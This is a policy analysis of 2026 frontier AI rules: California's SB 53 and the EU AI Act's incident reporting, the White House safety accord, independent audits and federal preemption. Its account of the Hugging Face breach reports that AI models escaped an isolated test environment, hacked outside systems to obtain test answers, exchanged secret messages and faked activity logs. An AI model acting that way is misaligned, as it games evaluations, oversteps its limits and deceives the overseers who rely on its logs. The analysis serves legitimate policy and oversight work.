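OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test of these reporting duties. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off their cyber safeguards and confined them to an isolated environment. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

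The table shows who was entitled to a report. For comparison, it assumes that OpenAI discovered the breach on 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced it.

| Rules | In force in July 2026? | Deadline | Did OpenAI have to report? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | 31 July | No, according to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | 19 July, had it applied | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, but without enforcement powers until August | 21 July for a serious cybersecurity breach | Lawyers disagree |

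Three of California's four categories require kinds of harm that did not occur in the hack. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for developers, told Fortune (2026) that the hack "caused real-world harm", but the known harm was damage to a company's systems, not bodily injury, and it was far below a billion dollars.

The remaining category, deception, has three conditions. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was uncertain whether the first was met, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the second was arguably met, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill and not to provoke an escape. They found the third hardest to satisfy, because a breach that did little damage is weak evidence of "materially increased catastrophic risk".

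At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In an independent report published later that month, Redwood Research and the evaluation group METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make deception much easier to argue than it was in July. The state could still reasonably decide that the third condition was not met, but it answered before the best evidence on the first condition was public.

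Arnold and Llerena criticise reporting duties that depend on facts only an investigation can establish. They propose that developers also report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

OpenAI filed a serious incident report in Europe. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the AI Act required it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it did, but that some future incidents may not have to be reported. The requirement is uncertain partly because the Act mainly governs models that a company has put on the European market, and one of the two models involved was unreleased. Euractiv, in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, adds that the Act does not make clear how severe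 an incident must be to require a report. In the separate "RubyGems" case, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company.

The AI Office has since gone further than California's emergency office could. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that it had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had broken into three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor people's use of their models. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under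 human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The companies may therefore have grounds to resist.

### What the public learned

Everything the American public knows about the breach came from the companies, from journalists or from investigators whom OpenAI let in. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own. In August, OpenAI staff told a security conference in Las Vegas that the models had worked together through message boards, as Fortune (2026) reports. According to the METR report, about 1,200 agents had found the board and 700 had joined the attack.

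OpenAI also set the limits of that investigation. It confined the researchers to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the breach. The number of models involved was unclear at first. OpenAI described two, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Bloomberg report that there were three.

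A mandatory report might not have added much. SB 53 requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. It does not require the developer to say how long it took to notice the incident, whether there were earlier warnings, or when it told the victim. Arnold and Llerena list all of these among the questions still open after OpenAI's first statement. The report would also have been confidential. The emergency office publishes only anonymised totals, and its first annual report is due from January 2027.

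The public therefore learned more from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures than it would have from legally required ones. But a company that discloses more than the law requires also attracts more criticism than one that stays silent, which discourages disclosure. Mission Local reports that Reuters journalists later linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which the company had not disclosed. SB 53 did not cover that incident either, nor those at Anthropic and Meta.

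### Evidence on compliance and cost

After almost a year, it is hard to tell how well developers comply. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, at the August hearing. The frameworks and release reports are public, but nobody outside a company can readily check whether its staff follow them, so the uncertainty does not mean that companies are breaking the law.

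The first public accusation came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. Critics alleged that OpenAI had released a model without following its own published plan, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). OpenAI apparently argued that the plan's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode replied that the company should have admitted the lapse or updated the plan before the release. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, but the state does not appear to have fined anyone under the law.

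Compliance costs are probably small, though no published figure confirms this. The legislature noted in the law that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. Their existing system cards also satisfy the duty to report on new models, and an incident report has only four short items. None of these duties requires a developer to delay a release, except perhaps to finish a document. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, approves of the law because disclosure leaves developers free to experiment in a way that technical mandates or prior approval would not.

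OpenAI's change of position also suggests that the burden is bearable. Its leaders opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed. In August 2026 the company said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). OpenAI had reasons besides safety to say this, because the breach had damaged its reputation and a stricter law would also bind its rivals. Still, a company would be unlikely to ask for a stronger version of a law that was seriously slowing it down.

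Wider incident reporting would place a greater burden on developers, partly because frequent reports take time from the people fixing the problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and a full report once the developer has contained the incident. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a developer that looks hard for problems does not suffer for finding them.

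### Whether disclosure changes what developers do

Critics object that a company can publish an excellent plan and remain as dangerous as before. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, while SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) similarly objects that enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

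Supporters reply that a company's safety promises become enforceable once the law requires it to publish them. The think tank Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into obligations the state can monitor and enforce. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety plan risked embarrassment. Now the attorney general can sue a large developer for doing so, without having to prove that anyone was hurt or that the state's idea of safety is better than the company's.

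*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, offers a second defence of disclosure laws. Legislators risk locking in rules that don't work if they act too early, and leaving the public exposed if they wait. A disclosure law produces evidence in the meantime. On this view, SB 53 is a first step and should be judged partly by whether it gives legislators the evidence they need to write better rules.

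The February dispute supports both sides. Critics could accuse OpenAI of a specific violation only because it had published its plan and was bound to follow it. But a company that faces penalties for breaking clear promises has a reason to make vague ones, such as a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards, which would be almost impossible to break. SB 53 sets no minimum standard to prevent this.

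The Hugging Face breach counts more strongly against the second defence, because the law produced almost none of the evidence that legislators wanted. But the breach exposed a flaw in the definition before anyone died, and both OpenAI and the state have responded by asking for a stronger law. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and to have the state set baseline standards instead of the companies. These changes would address the two main weaknesses, but SB 53 will not change until the legislature acts. The recommendations also include independent checks and a power to shut models down, which go well beyond disclosure.

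### When prevention fails

Safety frameworks mostly describe how a developer will prevent a disaster. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that they neglect how developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments would coordinate if prevention failed. A developer's plan may state when the developer would restrict a model, but other organisations cannot see how it would reach that decision or what it would expect of them. The developer and these organisations would be discussing those questions for the first time during a crisis.

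Mengesha's explanation is economic. A company that keeps staff and equipment on standby pays the whole cost, while everyone benefits, so each company prefers to let others prepare. Companies also like to keep their options open, which a detailed public plan would make harder.

Other fields have dealt with this by agreeing on procedures in advance. International health rules require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear regulators share a scale for rating accidents, so they don't have to argue about terms in the middle of one. Mengesha proposes something similar for AI, a Scenario Response Registry under a public authority:

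1. An independent panel writes scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies each file a plan that states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. The authority compares the plans and looks for gaps, overlaps and conflicts.
4. Drills and real incidents provide material for new scenarios.

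Organisations with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger they had set themselves was met.

The bond is a sensible answer to vague promises, but someone would have to decide whether the trigger had been met, and California could not easily settle that question even for the Hugging Face breach. A company that had to risk money on its plan would also have a strong reason to choose a trigger that was unlikely to apply.

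A smaller reform, which would need no registry, would be to require developers to warn any organisation their model breaks into. SB 53 requires developers to report qualifying incidents to the authorities, but it does not require them to warn the victim. The victim can usually close the breach fastest, and a short message would take the developer almost no effort.

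## Company pledges and independent audits

California's SB 53 makes large developers publish safety plans and follow them, but it does not require anyone outside the companies to check that they do. An independent audit would provide that check. In September 2026 six companies promised to hire auditors, under an accord that the Trump administration treats as an alternative to regulation.

### The September warnings

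The accord followed a public argument about whether developers were moving too fast. Amodei had published an essay warning about AI and called for an industry-wide slowdown, third-party audits and coordinated international guardrails, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

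On 13 September Trump said that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). Johnson said the same day that the country would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate AI. The next day Trump called the issue a "hoax" on social media and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Roll Call.

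Johnson then argued that companies could police themselves and should slow down if they wanted to. But Amodei had asked for the whole industry to slow down, which no company can bring about by slowing down on its own.

Two stronger arguments for self-regulation are that developers know their own systems better than any agency does and that rules go out of date. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump said it was very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models. Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI.

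Companies sometimes hold back models without a legal order. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns, and Altman said that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model". But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

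### What the companies signed

Trump published the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six technology leaders signed it with him: Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign.

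Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should:

- run "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as they should, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that stop them from hacking into systems;
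- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems;
- "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to make the same check from outside;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work, receive reports from the internal team and the auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies already did some of this or had promised to. The passage on hacking follows breaches disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mascellino notes that Anthropic alone had reported four by then. The promises of an outside auditor and a board committee are more valuable because they inform people who do not run the company day to day. If OpenAI's directors had received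 the staff warnings, they could have overruled the executives who dismissed those warnings.

The accord's main weakness is that the outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a developer reviews its AI agents' activity every Friday, an auditor could confirm that the reviews take place and approve the control, even though an agent can take over a network in a few hours.

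Trump called the accord "morally binding", which gives it no legal force, and Duball reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", but he described no penalty they could impose.

A company that broke its word would still risk its reputation and the government's goodwill. Export controls took Anthropic's models off the market in June, which showed the company that goodwill matters, but no company can tell whether missing an audit would lead to anything similar. The FTC may be the agency best placed to act on a broken promise, since it polices deceptive business practices. Duball points out that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

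Supporters of the accord disagree about whether it is enough. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu takes to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start. The text leaves the matter open, providing that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Critics doubt it will achieve much without a law. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

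### The December deadlines

The accord contained no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The deadlines below come from Stan and from the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

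| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How much authority it has |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must end |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | When the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether all six companies use the same minimum |
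| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | What happens if it does not meet |

The companies gave themselves four weeks to find auditors in a field with few experienced firms. They will also hire the auditors a month before the standards are due. This order makes some sense because an experienced auditor can point out a weak standard before the company adopts it. But an auditor who helps write a standard will later judge its own work.

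### How earlier pledges turned out

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July, eight more signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included having people inside and outside the company try to break its models, protecting model weights, and reporting on capabilities and safety. Like the 2026 accord, they carried no penalty for noncompliance.

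*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. The researchers split the commitments into 30 indicators, keeping the original wording. One indicator, for example, was whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. The researchers then searched documents that each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point for an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero if they did not.

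The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, scored at least 60 percent. The companies as a group did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven scored zero in that category, including Meta and Nvidia, which have now signed the 2026 accord.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, so they probably understate what companies did. Most of the commitments included no promise to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep security measures secret. Some signatories also had few models of their own to protect. The scores may make other companies look better than they should, because Wang and colleagues could not tell whether a company had changed its behaviour or was already doing what it promised.

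Even so, more than a year after most companies had signed, nobody outside the companies could tell whether about half of the promises had been kept. Wang and colleagues blame the lack of any way to monitor the pledges. They recommend that future commitments be precise, suit each company's type of business and allow the public to verify them, for example through a report six months later. The 2026 accord improves verification by providing for an outside auditor, but it is still vague and applies the same four steps to Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as to OpenAI.

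Twenty companies made the next major pledges at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish safety frameworks, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Zhang and colleagues report that about eighteen months later, eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework.

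*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. The frameworks scored poorly, partly because many of their commitments were too vague to check.

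Companies may not follow their safety frameworks, even good ones. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), it was often unclear whether they did. By then, Anthropic and G42, an Emirati technology company, had promised to commission outside reviews. Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause, which seems inconsistent with the promise it made in Seoul.

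The pledges still helped make safety frameworks normal among leading developers, and SB 53 then made the practice a legal duty. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who rejected Trump's word "hoax", told Roll Call that the industry should first work out how to regulate itself and what consequences rule-breakers should face, and that Congress could then write some of it into law. The 2026 accord could also provide a basis for legislation if its audits show which controls work.

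### What an auditor must be able to see

Financial auditing is the usual model for auditing AI developers. An American company that sells shares to the public must have an outside accountant examine its private records every year. The accountant publishes an opinion on whether the company's accounts are fair, so investors can rely on them without seeing the records.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for AI. Auditors would verify a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best methods. A developer with weak controls could therefore fail even if the controls worked as intended.

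Auditors who see only public information add little. Brundage and colleagues want companies to give auditors access to the inside of models, training processes, computing power allocation, decision records and staff interviews. They also want auditors to examine models the company uses only internally, which government testing under the June order can miss. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could review the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

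The proposed audit framework defines four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's own claims and assess the whole company. The framework recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. The accord doesn't specify a level, so two signatories could both keep their promise with audits of very different depth.

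The terms of access also matter. METR and Redwood Research had to leave OpenAI's safeguards out of their report on the Hugging Face breach, but an auditor under the accord would have to examine those safeguards.

Auditors also need to be able to talk to staff. On 9 October 2026, ten days after signing the accord, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

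The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. A company can have legitimate secrets that an employee should not share, even with a trusted evaluator, but it can use its secrecy rules to punish an employee for speaking frankly. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders. Written terms could reduce the problem by stating in advance what staff may discuss with an auditor and barring the company from punishing them for it. SB 53 does not protect reports to outside evaluators.

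### Standards, money and publicity

Accountants check a company's books against detailed rules that the company did not write, but AI audits have no equivalent rules yet. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, mentions a framework for AI safety audits that the start-up AIUC released in 2025 with contributions from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large American companies. Their involvement helps make the standard practical, but people who will have to meet a standard have reason to keep it easy.

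An auditor who depends on a client's fees also has a reason to please the client. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the books of the energy company Enron until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit. It also put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms.

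*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment on how the source of auditors' pay affects their reports. Factories in Gujarat, India, normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For about half of the factories studied, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

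Developers could pay into a similar fund, although random assignment would be harder with only six companies and few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues want companies to disclose their financial ties with auditors, and want a waiting period for people who move between the two. They also consider it urgent to look for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. The accord gives a board committee oversight of the auditor, as American law does in finance, but each company still hires its own auditor.

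Audit findings also have to reach people who can act on them. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board and, in some cases, to regulators, and publishing a summary without sensitive details. Neither the accord nor the December deadlines require the six companies to publish anything. If they keep their reports private, the public will be about as poorly informed as it was after the 2023 commitments.

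In finance, publishing a bad report can have consequences by itself, because investors may sell their shares. But a bad safety audit might not drive away customers who care mostly about a model's abilities. Governments could add consequences by buying AI only from developers that pass an audit, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. This would fit a deregulatory programme quite well, because developers could avoid the requirement by not selling to the government. Illinois goes further and will legally require audits in 2028, and some bills in Congress would require them nationally.

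How much an audit slows a company down depends mostly on when it happens. Auditors can examine a company's security and decision-making while its researchers keep working, so a yearly audit takes staff time but need not delay any model. An audit that had to finish before every release could delay each one by weeks, which matters when the lead over open-weight models is about three months. But Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days as a company changes its models. They suggest supplementing yearly audits with extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring in between.

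### Competing private verifiers

Some supporters of audits would go beyond pledges without setting up a large new regulator. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed such a system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It works roughly like this:

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as an upper limit on a particular risk.
2. It licenses several private organisations to verify that developers achieve the result, and lets each use its own methods.
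3. Every developer has to choose a verifier and pay for its services.
4. The government monitors the verifiers and can withdraw the licence of one that does poor work.

SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would have encouraged AI developers to get certified without requiring it. A developer certified by a state-approved body would have had some protection in lawsuits over harm its model caused.

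Private verifiers could pay AI experts market salaries, which government agencies often cannot. They could also update their tests faster than a legislature can change a law, and competition would reward those that found cheaper ways to check a model properly.

Competition among verifiers could equally reward leniency. If one verifier takes eight weeks, demands full access and sometimes refuses a certificate, while another takes two weeks and approves everyone, a developer in a hurry will prefer the second. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly paid agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could switch to one that gave better ratings. Legal protection for certified developers would make a lenient certificate more harmful, because people injured by the model might find it harder to win compensation.

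Judging verifiers by their results is a poor way for the government to detect lenient ones when the risk is catastrophic. In most years neither a strict verifier's clients nor a lenient one's will cause a disaster, so the two will look equally good. The method works for pollution because an inspector can measure it at any factory on any day.

Officials would therefore have to inspect the verifiers' methods and repeat some of their tests. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body to do this, modelled on the accounting board. It would write standards for the government to approve and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could be much smaller than an agency that tested every model itself, but it would need some of the same scarce experts, and the power to ask a developer for access when it suspected an auditor had been too lenient.

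## State laws or a single national standard

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo audits from 2028, unless Congress first overrides, or "preempts", its law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, and Congress can also forbid states to make rules on a whole subject. A president cannot preempt state laws alone, but he can propose a law, sue a state, or attach conditions to federal money where Congress has given him that discretion.

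In the United States, only state laws require safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. Whether federal deregulation leaves a gap depends on whether those laws stay in force and, if they don't, on what Congress replaces them with.

Suppose a state gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, and Congress then passes a law on the same subject. It could take one of these forms:

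- **A federal floor** of 15 days leaves the state's rule standing, so the developer still has to report to the state within 72 hours.
- **A federal ceiling** of 15 days cancels the state's rule, and no state may ask for anything faster.
- **A bare ban** cancels the state's rule and sets no federal deadline, so the developer doesn't have to report at all.

### The moratorium of 2025

Congress first considered blocking state AI laws without imposing federal duties on developers in exchange. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on such laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the moratorium covered laws that would "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but exempted laws that made AI easier to adopt.

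Senators planned to pass the budget by a procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state laws might not have qualified. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the ban in June as a condition that states had to meet to get broadband grants. A later compromise shortened the ban from ten years to five. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision entirely.

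If the House version had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53, which Newsom signed less than three months after the vote. Under the broadband version, California could have kept its law by refusing the money, but a poorer state would have found that harder. The lopsided vote is a weak guide to how senators would treat a national standard that states could not exceed, because the ban they voted on offered nothing in return.

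By November 2025, Republicans were seeking support for another attempt to preempt state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Congress again did not pass a preemption measure.

### The December 2025 order

Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 gave the attorney general 30 days to form the AI Litigation Task Force, which may challenge state laws on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal rules or are otherwise unlawful. The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws. States with such laws risk losing the broadband money they don't need for building networks, and other agencies may attach similar conditions to grants they control.

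The order also told presidential advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. The draft must not override lawful state rules on child safety, most state rules on data centres, or rules on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The list does not include catastrophic risk. The exemptions apply only to the proposed law, so the task force could still sue over a state child safety law.

Courts may not accept the argument that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that sets housing standards for pigs whose pork is sold in the state, although most of the farms were in other states. A frontier developer's challenge to SB 53 would be similar, and a judge might well reject it too.

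The order still stands, but it did not stop states from legislating. Hochul signed the final RAISE Act three months later, and Illinois passed its law in July. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published in October by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, described mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

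### The challenge to Colorado's law

The Justice Department has gone to court over a Colorado law that had little to do with frontier models. The law would have required companies that make or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Trump's order criticised it by name, on the grounds that it might force models to give false results. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the law, and the department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

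Colorado then replaced the law with SB 189, which puts lighter requirements on businesses. The federal challenge may have contributed, but Colorado's politicians had already postponed the law and were trying to rewrite it before Trump's order. Because the law was replaced, the case has settled little about how far states can regulate AI. It would be a weak precedent against SB 53 anyway, because SB 53 requires developers to disclose their safety practices and doesn't tell them what a model's answers should be.

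### The three-year ceiling in the June 2026 draft

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for comment, but had not yet introduced it in Congress. The draft would bar states for three years from adopting, keeping or enforcing a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". In exchange, it would impose federal duties on frontier developers covering safety plans, incident reports and audits.

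The draft defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including choosing training goals, training the model and testing whether it is ready. States could still apply general laws, such as those against fraud, and regulate how companies offer and use AI afterwards.

Readers of the draft disagreed about which state laws it would displace. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) listed California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, on marking AI-generated images, sound and video. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the wording could also displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said Illinois's law would survive.

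The disagreement comes from the phrase "specifically regulating", which no existing preemption law uses. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, describes two ways a court could read it. The court could ask whether the text of a state law mentions AI development, or whether the law in effect regulates development, whatever its wording. Bullock expects the second reading. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain pig meat. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court found that the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses.

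Suppose a state forbids companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The law regulates a product on sale, but if a company could comply only by retraining its model, a court might treat it as a rule on development and strike it down. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly displace AB 2013, Colorado's SB 189 and a Texas law that forbids developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He is unsure whether it would also displace the many state laws on chatbots and children.

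### Why Bullock called the draft net-negative

Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but thought passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

His praise is based on the federal government's ability to write and enforce detailed rules. California cannot easily make a developer improve a vague safety plan, and Bullock calls xAI's plan "barebones". Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for such plans. Illinois leaves auditors' standards largely to "generally accepted" practice and lets developers choose and pay their auditors. Federal officials could license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest. He also argues that a capable regulator takes years to build, so the government should start before it urgently needs one.

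He objects partly because of the number of existing laws at risk, but more because of the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. As models become more dangerous, legislators will probably accept rules that were politically impossible in 2026. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has. If Congress blocked the states and then failed to update its own law, a framework designed for 2026 could end up governing far more capable models.

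He did not object to federal duties on transparency, incidents and audits replacing only the state versions of the same duties.

The objection assumes that states would use those three years to pass stronger laws, and their actions since then support that assumption. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July, and in November Newsom proposed strengthening SB 53. The June draft would probably have blocked much of that until 2029. The best reply is that the ceiling was temporary, whereas a new federal regulator would have outlasted it. That reply is weaker if Congress can't be trusted to let the ceiling expire, or if the next few years turn out to be the dangerous ones.

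### From a narrower ceiling to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier parts of the draft and introduced them in July as the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Despite the word "new," the summary names existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. States would keep their laws protecting minors and their rules for companies that deploy AI. The summary mentions no three-year limit, so the new restriction on states was narrower than the old one but possibly permanent.

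This was close to the exchange Bullock had wanted. In *What They're Saying*, a set of reactions published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, he called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still wanted some flaws fixed. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would still displace state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

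The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on audits, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. The bill gave a new Commerce Department official 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety plans and write rules for licensing auditors. If the bill's ceiling on state rules applied as soon as the president signed it, the state requirements could disappear about six months before the federal ones were complete, or longer if the department missed its deadline.

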